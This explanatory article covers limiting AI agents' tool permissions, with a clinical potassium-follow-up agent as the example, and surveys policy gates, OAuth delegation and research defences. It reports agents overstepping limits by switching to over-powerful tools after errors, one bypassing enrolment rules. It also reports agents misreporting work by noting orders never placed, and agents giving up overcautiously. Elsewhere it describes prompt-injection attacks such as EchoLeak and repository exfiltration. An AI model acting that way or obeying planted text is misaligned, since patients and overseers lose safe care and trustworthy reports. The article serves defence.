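# Limiting AI agents: tool permissions, failure containment and responsibility, with clinical care as the main example

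## What AI agents do and why their permissions matter

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling software tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which by itself only turns text into more text. Tools let it act on other systems, for example by searching a database, sending an email or entering a drug order. Someone has to decide which tools an agent may use, and that decision limits the harm it can do when something goes wrong. The decision is especially important in hospitals and clinics, because their staff already prescribe, order tests and write to patients through software that an agent can also operate.

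### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent needs an email search, some retrievals and a write to local storage to do it. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, built the same kind of loop around an electronic health record, with de-identified patient data and 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between physicians. One turn runs like this:

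1. The model reads its context, which holds the instruction (the clinician's role, the patient's identifier, the date, the work to do) and every result so far.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments, such as a search for one patient's potassium results.
3. Separate software carries out the call against the record.
4. That software adds the result to the context, and the model chooses its next call.

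The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, when it reaches the limit of 100 turns, or when a safeguard stops it, for instance because the agent is repeating the same steps. The tasks need 27 tool calls on average.

Liu and colleagues also describe the loop formally. At turn t, the model chooses a call aₜ based on the instruction and the earlier results o₁ to oₜ₋₁, and the record moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). The state changes only if the call writes to the record, for example by adding a prescription. The model receives only the results of its searches, never the whole state, so a drug it did not look up does not affect its choices.

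The model also has no direct access to the record. It proposes an action, which the software in step 3 carries out but could block. Any firm limit on an agent has to be enforced at step 3 or later.

### An example: following up potassium results

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of clinical agents, includes a task about potassium, a blood salt that can disturb the heart's rhythm when its level is too high or low. The agent checks a patient's latest value and, if it is below a threshold, orders replacement potassium by mouth, 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below. If the threshold is 3.5 and the reading is 3.2, the agent should order 30 milliequivalents.

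Now imagine an outpatient clinic that gives an agent a wider version of this job. Each morning it goes through new results and follows up every potassium value outside the normal range. The clinic is invented, but its tools are ordinary ones:

| Tool | Effect of a correct call | Possible effect of a wrong call |
|---|---|---|
| Read laboratory results | Fetches potassium values with dates and units | The agent acts on an old value, or on another patient's |
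| Read the medication list | Fetches current drugs and doses | The agent misses a drug that raises potassium |
| Message the patient | Sends advice or a request | The patient gets false reassurance, or a stranger gets private information |
| Order a repeat test | Books another blood sample | The patient has a needless blood draw, or nobody repeats a test that mattered |
| Change a dose | Alters an active prescription | The patient takes too much or too little of a drug |

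Suppose the agent finds a potassium value of 5.8, which is high, halves the dose of a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium, and messages the patient. Two days later the laboratory reports that blood cells had burst in the tube. Burst cells release potassium, so the reading was falsely high and the patient has been on half a dose for no reason. Should the agent have been allowed to change a dose, or only to order the repeat test? How does the clinic find the mistake, restore the prescription and make sure the patient knows? And who is responsible: the company that built the agent, the clinic that deployed it, or the physician who was supposed to be supervising it?

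Those are the three questions that any agent with tools raises: what it may do, what happens when it fails, and who is responsible.

### When a system acts instead of advising

A chatbot asked about the same value would have produced a paragraph. A clinician would have read it, perhaps wondered about the sample, and ordered a second test. This reading works as a safety check, though nobody designed it as one, and an agent with write access can skip it. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) contrasts agents with older transcription tools. When an older tool mishears a word, the result is a flawed note, while an agent may go on to issue medication orders from that note before a clinician steps in.

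A small mistake early in a sequence can also grow into a serious action later, since each step builds on the last (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*). As a rough calculation, if each of 27 calls had a 99% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all 27 would be right only about 76% of the time. Real agents may do better than this by noticing and correcting mistakes, but they may also do worse, because one false belief about a patient can spoil several calls at once.

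The line between advice and action is blurry. According to *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), agents connected to health records may influence clinical decisions even when they place no orders. An agent that only summarises the morning's potassium results can still leave one out. Other systems prepare actions in a form that software can execute. Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe turns audio recordings of patient visits into chart updates such as diagnoses, prescriptions or laboratory orders. According to *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), the system works in five stages and can produce only a limited set of action types, and reviewers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. It is therefore useful to ask which changes a clinical agent can make and how far each one gets before a person sees it.

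### Three causes of harm

An agent can do damage because the model makes a mistake, because someone has planted instructions in what it reads, or because the software around it is faulty, and the results can look the same from outside.

**Honest model error** occurs when the model gets something wrong even though nobody has interfered and the tools work. Liu and colleagues broke their tasks into 670 checkpoints and sorted the failures of 12 models. About half of the failures concerned clinical reasoning, and 19% concerned carrying out actions. The two models they examined most closely, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rarely reached flatly wrong conclusions. More often, they were on the right track but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Some errors contradicted the chart. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug that the record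 plainly listed.

The most common failure of action in those two models was writing the correct step in the note but never creating the order. In the potassium clinic, the chart would show that a repeat test was on its way, but the laboratory would have no request for one. A physician who read the note could reasonably assume the test had been ordered and move on to the next patient.

**Prompt injection** is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. A document from outside the clinic might contain a line, invisible on the page, telling the agent to mark all abnormal results as reviewed. Qi and colleagues observe that such an attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but can make an agent expose data or take irreversible actions. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to a company's own data. Before Microsoft patched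 the flaw, a specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive information without the user clicking on anything.

Banning agents from following instructions found in documents would not solve this problem. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents need to pick up instructions as they work. Tool documentation, for example, is outside text that changes what an agent does. A useful instruction differs from an attack in where it came from and how far it shifts the task, and current agents cannot reliably check where text came from.

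**A fault in the surrounding software.** Even when the model chooses the right action, the surrounding software may fail to carry it out or may return false information. The test software for *MedAgentBench* does both by design. Restarting the simulated record takes around 90 seconds, so Jiang and colleagues decided never to send the agents' orders to it. Their program checks that an order is readable data, returns a success message to the agent, and writes nothing to the record. This is sensible in a benchmark that grades the order itself, but if the software connecting an agent to a hospital's records did the same, the agent would tell patients about tests that had not been booked.

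The order is missing again, but the cause is different and so is the fix. A better model would omit fewer orders, but it would not fix a connection that reports false successes. Better models may also follow injected instructions less often, though Christodorescu and colleagues warn that defences relying on the model to detect them can fail when attackers adapt. To tell which of the three problems occurred, a clinic needs a record of what the model requested and what the other software did in response.

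### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer scientists worked out the main idea for limiting all three long before language models existed. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including least privilege, which means that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle was meant mainly to limit damage from "an accident or error", ahead of deliberate misuse. Their example is the military rule of "need-to-know", under which people see only the information their duties require.

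Two of their other principles make it work in practice. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has only the access that someone has expressly granted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions can allow unwanted access for years. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, including repeat ones.

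Least privilege is very useful for the potassium agent because it does not depend on knowing why the agent might fail. If the agent has no tool for changing doses, neither a misread value nor a planted instruction can make it change one, and a faulty connection cannot garble a dose-change command. However, a clinician must then make every dose change by hand, including the easy ones.

The principle does not, however, stop a program from misusing authority it needs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case. The computer company Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. Tymshare gave it permission to write files in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user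 had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the output there and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Such a program is a "confused deputy", one that acts for someone else and can be tricked into misusing its own authority on their behalf. AI agents fit this description closely. A patient who cannot change a prescription can still send a message claiming that the doctor has doubled the dose, and an agent with the clinic's authority might enter the change. This could happen even if the patient believes the claim. Hardy proposed replacing general permission with "capabilities", tokens that each identify one file and authorise its use. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a token the user had supplied.

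He also noticed that the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the extra permission. Agents have the same problem. An agent that takes a patient's word about doses can do limited damage while it can only draft replies for a nurse, but it becomes dangerous once someone gives it a tool that changes doses.

Working out the minimum privileges a program needs is harder for a general-purpose agent than it was for a compiler. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a developer who tells an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a project tracker. The agent needs to open that page and write in one box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read the page. Because no programmer fixed the agent's purpose in advance, the right permissions change with each request. They argue against relying on the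 model to police itself, since an attacker can keep looking for the 1% of cases that a 99% reliable guard lets through. Permissions are easier to set for the potassium agent because its job is narrow and repeats every morning, so the clinic can choose the tools beforehand and write policy rules for each.

### How far clinical agents have come

Clinical agents are in use, mostly for administration, but the evidence behind them is thin. Xu and colleagues catalogued 29 agents in searches that ended in October 2025 and graded the evidence for each. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had only early tests, by observation or simulation, that did not measure effects on patients. None had been tested in a prospective study of clinical impact or a randomised trial. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies up to the same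 month and likewise found research concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, by the consultants McHugh and Higley (2026), cites a Microsoft study from December 2025 in which 3% of surveyed health system leaders were actively deploying agents and about three quarters were running pilots or exploring.

Those counts are about a year old, and newer models have come out quickly since. In *PhysicianBench*, from May 2026, the best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three of three attempts. One success on a case is therefore weak evidence that an agent left alone would succeed on the next attempt. The October version of *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents one attempt at each of 75 tasks, ranging from database queries to reading scans. Newer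 models led, with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeding on 57.3% and GPT-6 Astra on 50.7%. The two suites test different work, so their results do not show a trend. *HealthAgentBench* also includes CT and MRI tasks, which were especially hard and have little to do with following up a blood test.

Reports from live use are rarer. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, analysed 107 pieces of feedback on Hyperscribe over three months, during which error reports fell from 79% of the feedback to 30%. The fall is encouraging, but these figures are shares of voluntary feedback, not error rates, and the lead author works for the manufacturer.

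Agents are gaining more tasks and more access. Utah has a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. In October 2026 Epic, a major American vendor of health record software, launched a feature that lets its agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The feature also covers agents that health systems build with Epic's tools. The company is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). A hospital that connects another application to an agent already in service is extending the agent's access, as Tymshare did with its compiler, and has the same reason to check again what the agent can reach.

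## Limiting which tools an agent can use, and how

Giving an agent a tool leaves open what it may do with it. A clinic that lets its potassium agent order blood tests still has to settle which tests, for which patients and how often. Software frameworks for building agents often skip this step, so that once a developer gives the model a tool, the model can call it with any arguments. A clinic can narrow access at five levels:

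| Level | What the clinic decides | Potassium agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Which tools the model knows about | Four tools, none of which changes a dose |
| Use at this step | Whether the agent may call a tool now | No repeat test until it has read the latest result |
| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | This patient, and potassium only |
| Data returned | How much of the record comes back | Recent potassium and kidney results, not the whole chart |
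| Delegation | What a second agent receives | A helper that drafts messages can read one result and order nothing |

The bluntest limit is on which tools the agent can see. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) treat a visible tool as temporary authority. If an agent summarising an attacker's email can also see tools for sending, forwarding and deleting mail, the only protection left is that the model may refuse to misuse them. Their system shows a risky tool only when the current step needs it and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation, for instance when the user has confirmed the recipient. The software must also block calls to hidden tools, because a model can guess a tool's name and call it.

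Limits on the arguments an agent can pass to a tool are necessary because the same tool can do small things and large ones. Most web services use OAuth, a standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf, and an OAuth permission normally covers a tool whatever its arguments. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers, and if the user agrees, the agent can transfer any amount to anyone.

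The data a tool returns affects safety as well as privacy, because all of it enters the model's context and any of it may contain a planted instruction. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a user's calendar. A tool that reads the calendar can answer it, and so can a tool that searches the user's whole workspace, but the workspace search also opens emails and files.

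An agent may also hand part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that each handover should be able to reduce authority but never add to it.

### One call through a policy gate

A policy gate is software outside the model that checks every tool call and allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person. The clinic can write the potassium agent's policy by hand. In this version, a scheduling program starts a separate task for each abnormal result.

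```
Set by the scheduler when the task starts:
    task.patient = the patient with the abnormal result

Tools the agent can see:
    read_results, read_medications, order_test, message_patient

For every call:
    if the tool is not in the list above:          REFUSE
    if call.patient is not task.patient:           REFUSE

    read_results:
        if the test is potassium or kidney function
        and the result is less than a year old:    ALLOW

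    read_medications:                              ALLOW

    order_test:
        if the test is not potassium:              REFUSE
        if the agent has not read the latest
        result during this task:                   REFUSE
        if anyone has ordered a potassium test for
        this patient in the past 24 hours:         ASK A NURSE
        otherwise:                                 ALLOW

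    message_patient:
        if the text is an approved template and the
        address is the one in the record:          ALLOW
        otherwise:                                 ASK A NURSE

    anything else:                                 REFUSE
```

The policy has no rule about doses because the agent has no tool for changing one.

In the earlier example, burst blood cells in a spoiled sample raised the reading to 5.8. The agent reads the result and tries to repeat the test.

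1. The model writes a call to `order_test` with the patient's number and the name of the test.
2. The gate intercepts the call before it reaches the laboratory's ordering system, and finds the tool on the list.
3. It compares the patient number in the call with the one the scheduler set.
4. It confirms that the test is potassium and that the agent has read the latest result, then searches the record for other potassium orders in the past 24 hours and finds none.
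5. It forwards the order, logs the call and the decision, and returns the ordering system's reply to the model.

If the model then tries to halve the dose of the blood pressure drug, the gate blocks the call and returns the refusal as a tool result. The patient stays on the full dose until the second sample comes back. But the gate did not detect that the first reading was false. It would also have allowed an unnecessary repeat of an accurate test, since that call breaks no rule.

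The clinic should probably also put the same rules in the model's instructions, so that the model makes fewer calls that the gate blocks, but instructions cannot replace the gate. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a model can respond differently to the same prompt because its output is partly random, and nobody can prove that it will always enforce a policy. The model also reads the chart alongside its rules, so an instruction planted in the chart reaches the same component that has to resist it. The gate compares structured values such as patient numbers, so persuasive text in a patient's message cannot make it accept a mismatch.

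The gate depends on the facts it receives, so in the potassium policy the patient's identity comes from the scheduler and the order history from the record, never from the agent's account. Iyer and Babu tested their defence without that separation, and it collapsed when injected text could forge the facts that unlocked a risky tool.

Every tool call must also pass through the gate. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) present a gate that can run as a separate server between an agent and its tools. They acknowledge that this version cannot control tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through the server.

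### What health record permissions can express

Health record systems already have a permission language that covers part of this policy. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging medical data, and it divides a record into types of resource, such as an Observation (for example, a test result) or a MedicationRequest (a prescription). SMART on FHIR adds OAuth permissions, called scopes. Each scope states whose data an application may reach, which type of resource, and which operations, with single letters for create, read, update, delete and search. The potassium agent might have these:

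```
patient/Observation.rs          read and search one patient's results
patient/MedicationRequest.rs    read and search that patient's prescriptions
patient/ServiceRequest.c        create an order, such as a blood test
```

None of these scopes lets the agent create or update a prescription, so the record server would reject a dose change even if the clinic's own gate had failed. Newer versions of the standard also let a scope include a filter, such as laboratory results only, although servers differ in what they support.

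Other parts of the policy do not fit into scopes. Permission to create a ServiceRequest, on its own, covers an MRI scan as well as a potassium test. A scope also cannot express "once in 24 hours", because that depends on what has already happened. "This patient only" is hard to enforce with scopes too. Scopes that begin with `patient/` work when someone has selected a patient, but a program that runs every morning without a user usually has `system/` scopes, which can cover every patient the clinic has given it access to. The clinic would need to issue a separate credential for each task, limited to one patient, or leave that check to the gate.

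Sharma and colleagues argue that adding finer scopes to the standard cannot work in general, because the combinations of arguments multiply and some values do not exist until the task is under way. In *MedAgentBench*, for example, the replacement dose depends on a laboratory result, so nobody can write the dose into a permission before that result arrives.

Restrictions also get lost between systems. Wei and Xiong describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The agent's credential records this as permission to send mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid, so no system checks that the summary is going to Alice.

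### Systems that produce the rules automatically

An assistant that takes any request needs new limits each time, and researchers have tried several ways of producing them automatically.

**Progent** uses a gate much like the clinic's. Each rule covers a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the call. The gate applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. Unlike the clinic's policy, Progent's is written by a language model, which works from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. When the agent finds that the list includes a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, the model proposes adding the tools for it.

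An attacker could use a planted instruction to request more tools in the same way, so Progent compares the policy before and after each change. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old policy refused. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison without a language model. Any other change needs a person's approval or a setting, chosen in advance, that permits it.

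Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in the data. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time. A policy written from the user's request alone, before the agent had read anything, cut that to 2.5%, and updating the policy cut it further to 1.0%. On ASB, another test of planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

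These strong results are for GPT-4o, an old model that was easy to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most of the attacks unaided, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. In the main tests, every policy expansion was also approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed that review. The model that writes and revises the policy also adds running costs.

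MiniScope starts from permissions that services already publish. Some OAuth scopes include others; for example, permission to manage email includes permission to read it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses this ordering to work out a minimal set of permissions for the agent's plan. If several sets qualify, it chooses between them by giving each a penalty score, then asks the user to approve the result. Nobody has to write rules, but ordinary OAuth scopes still do not limit the arguments an agent passes to a tool.

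PAuth, designed by Sharma and colleagues, limits an agent to the specific actions that the user's request calls for. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request so that the agent cannot alter it. A language model on Chase's server translates the request into a short program, from which ordinary software extracts the exact payment Chase should expect. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records where the number came from. Chase checks the signature and the condition, divides by four, and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase checks with the user. A potassium dose could be checked the same way, with the laboratory signing the test result.

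In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks. When the researchers changed a value, swapped a tool or skipped a condition, the server stopped the call and asked the user in all 634 cases. However, Sharma and colleagues assumed that the user's request was unambiguous, which instructions in a busy clinic often are not. Every participating server also needs access to a language model and receives the full text of the request, which may contain medical details. When a value depends on the agent's judgement, such as the wording of a message to a patient, the server cannot predict it, so the user has to approve the call.

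**CaMeL** separates the instructions an agent trusts from the data it reads. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, the agent first writes a program to carry out the user's request, and other software can then analyse how data would move through it. Text in an email may supply a value but cannot add a step. If a patient wrote that the doctor had doubled a dose, a rule on data flow could allow the claim into a note for the nurse but keep it out of the prescription. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and makes it less useful. The loss of usefulness is probably smaller for following up potassium levels, which takes the same few steps each time, than for working through a difficult case, where a physician often changes course because of something in the chart.

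The scores cannot be used to rank PAuth and Progent because PAuth's test counts calls that a server wrongly accepts, while Progent's counts attacks that achieve their goal. For the potassium clinic, the hand-written policy is still the best starting point because a nurse can read it and object to it. Generated policies are more useful for agents whose next request nobody can predict.

### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

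Suppose the clinic later makes two modest-looking changes, letting its agent read patients' replies and answer them in free text. Because the agent can already read medical records, an instruction planted in a reply could now make it send someone's medication list to a stranger.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) discusses the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. It cites a reported attack in which text in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A common type of access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach, but the agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

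One option is the Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of the following within one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate outside. Taking a permission away halfway through does not reset the count, because whatever the agent has read is still in its context. Sub-agents inherit the count. The potassium agent reads medical records and orders tests, so under this rule it should not read patients' replies. The rule is also a reason to give the agent only a few results and the medication list, since a full chart contains letters and other documents that outsiders wrote.

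A clinic could write such bans into its policy. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes listing forbidden combinations, setting maximum permissions for each role, and using a classifier to narrow those permissions for each task.

If a second agent reads the patients' replies instead, a planted instruction can still reach the potassium agent a day later if the second agent writes summaries into a part of the record that the potassium agent reads. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to map these routes. The map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly, provided that their combined permissions span more of the organisation than a threshold the organisation has set. To judge an agent, a reviewer then counts the actions of every agent that it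 can reach along the arrows.

This deliberately overstates the danger, because a possible route is not necessarily a working attack. So far it is only a theory with a worked example, but a hospital could use it as a check whenever it adds an agent. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss the problem.

A numerical limit on each agent does not limit their combined total either. Wei and Xiong note that two agents each allowed one purchase will make two. If the clinic ran a second agent for kidney disease, with its own allowance of one potassium test a day, a patient could have blood taken twice for the same reason. The policy above tries to prevent this by counting orders from anyone. But two agents that check at the same moment could both find no earlier order, so the gate has to check the allowance and reserve it in a single step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using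 AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on accumulated effects as one of the main gaps in current systems.

### Do agents choose the least powerful tool?

A policy often leaves an agent with several tools that would do the job. Yang and colleagues tested which ones agents choose. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare. Each scenario offers six tools that can each complete the task, three of them ordinary and three with more authority than the task needs. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call works. An agent fails the test if it uses an over-powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

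Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In the healthcare scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 1.5% of the time, GPT-5.2 3.1% and Qwen3-8B 64.6%. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the figures are better evidence of a tendency than of how current products behave.

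The errors often led models to choose over-powerful tools. GPT-5.2 picked one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 35 it did so after trying two ordinary tools. After one temporary error in a scenario about enrolling a student, a small Qwen model switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules. A clinical agent with access to an emergency ordering tool that doesn't check for duplicates might likewise switch to it if the laboratory connection dropped.

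General safety training did not reliably reduce the use of over-powerful tools. It cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score on a separate test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of over-powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests evidently does not teach a model to choose less powerful tools for harmless tasks. Instructions to prefer the least powerful tool helped, though less after errors. Training models specifically to make this choice worked better, and lowered Qwen3-8B's use of over-powerful tools to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities.

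A model might also choose better if it knew how powerful each tool was. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and compared it with an instruction to prefer minimal permissions. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

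| What the model received | Used an over-powerful tool too early | Finished without any over-powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the benchmark's failure rate but barely changed how often the model finished safely. With labels, the model tended to try each ordinary tool once and then turn to a powerful one. The benchmark does not count that as a failure, even though a second try with any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction probably helped more because it told the model to retry.

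The information about privilege mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the labels with irrelevant response times, no model improved, and DeepSeek-v3.2 worsened by 12.1 percentage points. In a smaller test on two models, labels still helped when 30% of their values were random. A model can also be too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of scenarios without the extra instruction, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. With the instruction, it completed 32.0%.

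Labels and instructions take almost no effort to add, so a clinic has little reason to leave them out. But they are no substitute for removing a tool, because with both in place, Qwen3.5-397B still used an over-powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios.

### Who writes a correct policy?

A gate enforces a mistaken rule as consistently as a good one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make errors when they write them. Using a language model to write the policy saves work, but the limits then depend on how well the model understands the task.

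Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the potassium agent needs to know whether a patient takes a drug that raises potassium. It could read the medication list or the latest clinic letter, but each contains private details that the other lacks, so neither is the narrower choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether its answer is unique, and that ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. Agents' scores on that benchmark therefore come from the clearer cases.

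Ready-made add-ons make it even harder to match permissions to a request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 "skills", downloadable packages of instructions and code for agents, and found that 6,590 took actions beyond what a user's task allowed or required. One was meant to track work sessions on the user's computer, but it also told the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, a messaging service, which would be fine if the user had asked for it.

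Wu and colleagues test whether an action is necessary by replaying the task without it and checking whether the agent still achieves the user's goal. This is a sensible test for a work tracker, but it could mislead a clinic. An agent can order a repeat potassium test without reading the medication list, so the replay might mark reading the list as unnecessary, although a clinician would want it as a safety check. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide what counts as finishing the task, and someone who knows the software has to turn that into conditions on tools and arguments.

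They also need to find out when the policy is too strict. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice quickly when a system refused a legitimate request, but an agent may not report the refusal. Progent's standard refusal message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue. If a potassium agent's order were refused, it could write "repeat test advised" in the chart and move to the next patient, leaving the same misleading note as an agent that forgot to place the order.

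Researchers count wrong refusals in different ways. Iyer and Babu use an "over-block rate", the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the system never showed the agent a tool it legitimately needed. In PAuth, a wrong refusal means the user is asked an extra question. If a cautious agent gives up, Parkinson and colleagues record the task as not completed. None of these measures includes the harm from the delay.

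For the potassium clinic, that harm matters most. If the cells in the repeat sample also burst, the patient needs a third sample within 24 hours, and the policy sends the order to a nurse who may be busy. The clinic should have a clinician review a sample of refused calls, including those where the agent found another way to finish, and record how long each patient waited. A simple percentage would count a needless question about a message template the same as a late test for someone whose potassium really is dangerously high.

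## Giving agents their own identity and credentials

When the potassium agent orders a repeat test, the name on the order in the health record depends on how the agent logs in. It can use a clinician's login or a service account, which is a login for software that several programs may share. It can also have its own identity and act on behalf of a named person.

Suppose a patient complains about a needless blood draw, and the clinic looks up the order. Dr Osei, the physician in charge of potassium follow-up, was also using the health record that morning.

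| How the agent logs in | Log entry | What the entry establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Dr Osei | Dr Osei ordered a potassium test at 10:04 | The order came through Dr Osei's account | Whether Dr Osei or the agent placed it |
| Through a shared service account | Clinic-automation ordered a potassium test at 10:04 | A program placed the order | Which program, and on whose authority |
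| As itself, for Dr Osei | Potassium-agent, acting for Dr Osei, ordered a potassium test at 10:04 | Which agent placed the order, and whose authority it used | Whether the patient needed the test |

A borrowed login also gives the agent every permission Dr Osei has, including prescribing, and the clinic cannot cut off the agent without locking her out. If several programs share an account, disabling it stops them all. Microsoft, which sells identity software, warns in its guidance on agent permissions that secrets shared between agents "erase accountability" and make access slow to withdraw. It recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, a written purpose and a named human owner.

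The log also needs enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Microsoft's list of what to record includes the agent's identity, its role and permissions at the time, the data it touched, the action, the person it acted for, the time, and a reference number linking the agent's request to the tool call and the resulting change. Saving only the model's written answers is not enough for an investigation, since an agent can say it ordered a test without doing so.

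### Delegated access, step by step

OAuth lets Dr Osei lend the agent part of her authority without giving it her password. In the potassium clinic, this could work as follows:

1. The clinic registers the agent with its authorisation server, the software that issues access tokens. The agent receives its own identity and a secret key to prove it.
2. Dr Osei logs in and agrees that the agent may read results and medication lists, and order tests, for her patients. The server keeps this agreement as a standing grant, because the agent starts at 6 a.m., when she is not there to approve anything.
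3. The scheduler starts a task for one abnormal result. The agent uses the grant to request a token for that patient and task, valid for ten minutes.
4. The agent attaches the token to each call. The health record checks that the authorisation server signed the token, that it has not expired and that it covers the request.
5. If a helper agent is to draft a message, the potassium agent requests a separate token that lets the helper read one result for two minutes.
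6. Both tokens expire, and the agent has to request a new one for the next patient.

The token in step 3 might contain:

```
subject     dr-osei            the person whose authority the agent uses
actor       potassium-agent    the agent making the request
audience    health-record      the only system that should accept the token
scope       read results, read medications, order tests
patient     4182
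task        potassium follow-up
expires     06:10
```

OAuth itself does not define the patient and task fields, so the clinic has to make sure that its authorisation server and its health record treat them the same way. The server should calculate the token's permissions like this, where ∩ means "only what both sides allow":

task token = Dr Osei's permissions ∩ the agent's approved permissions ∩ what the task needs

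Dr Osei can prescribe, but no token should let the agent do so, because the clinic never approved it for prescribing. If she loses access to a patient's record, the agent's next token will not cover that patient either.

Step 5 uses OAuth Token Exchange, an extension from 2020. The potassium agent sends the server its own token and proof of the helper's identity. The server returns a new token that names Dr Osei as the subject, the helper as the actor and the potassium agent as the previous actor, so the clinic can trace a request back through both agents to the physician. The extension also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Dr Osei. The health record then cannot distinguish the agents from her, which is the same problem as with the borrowed login.

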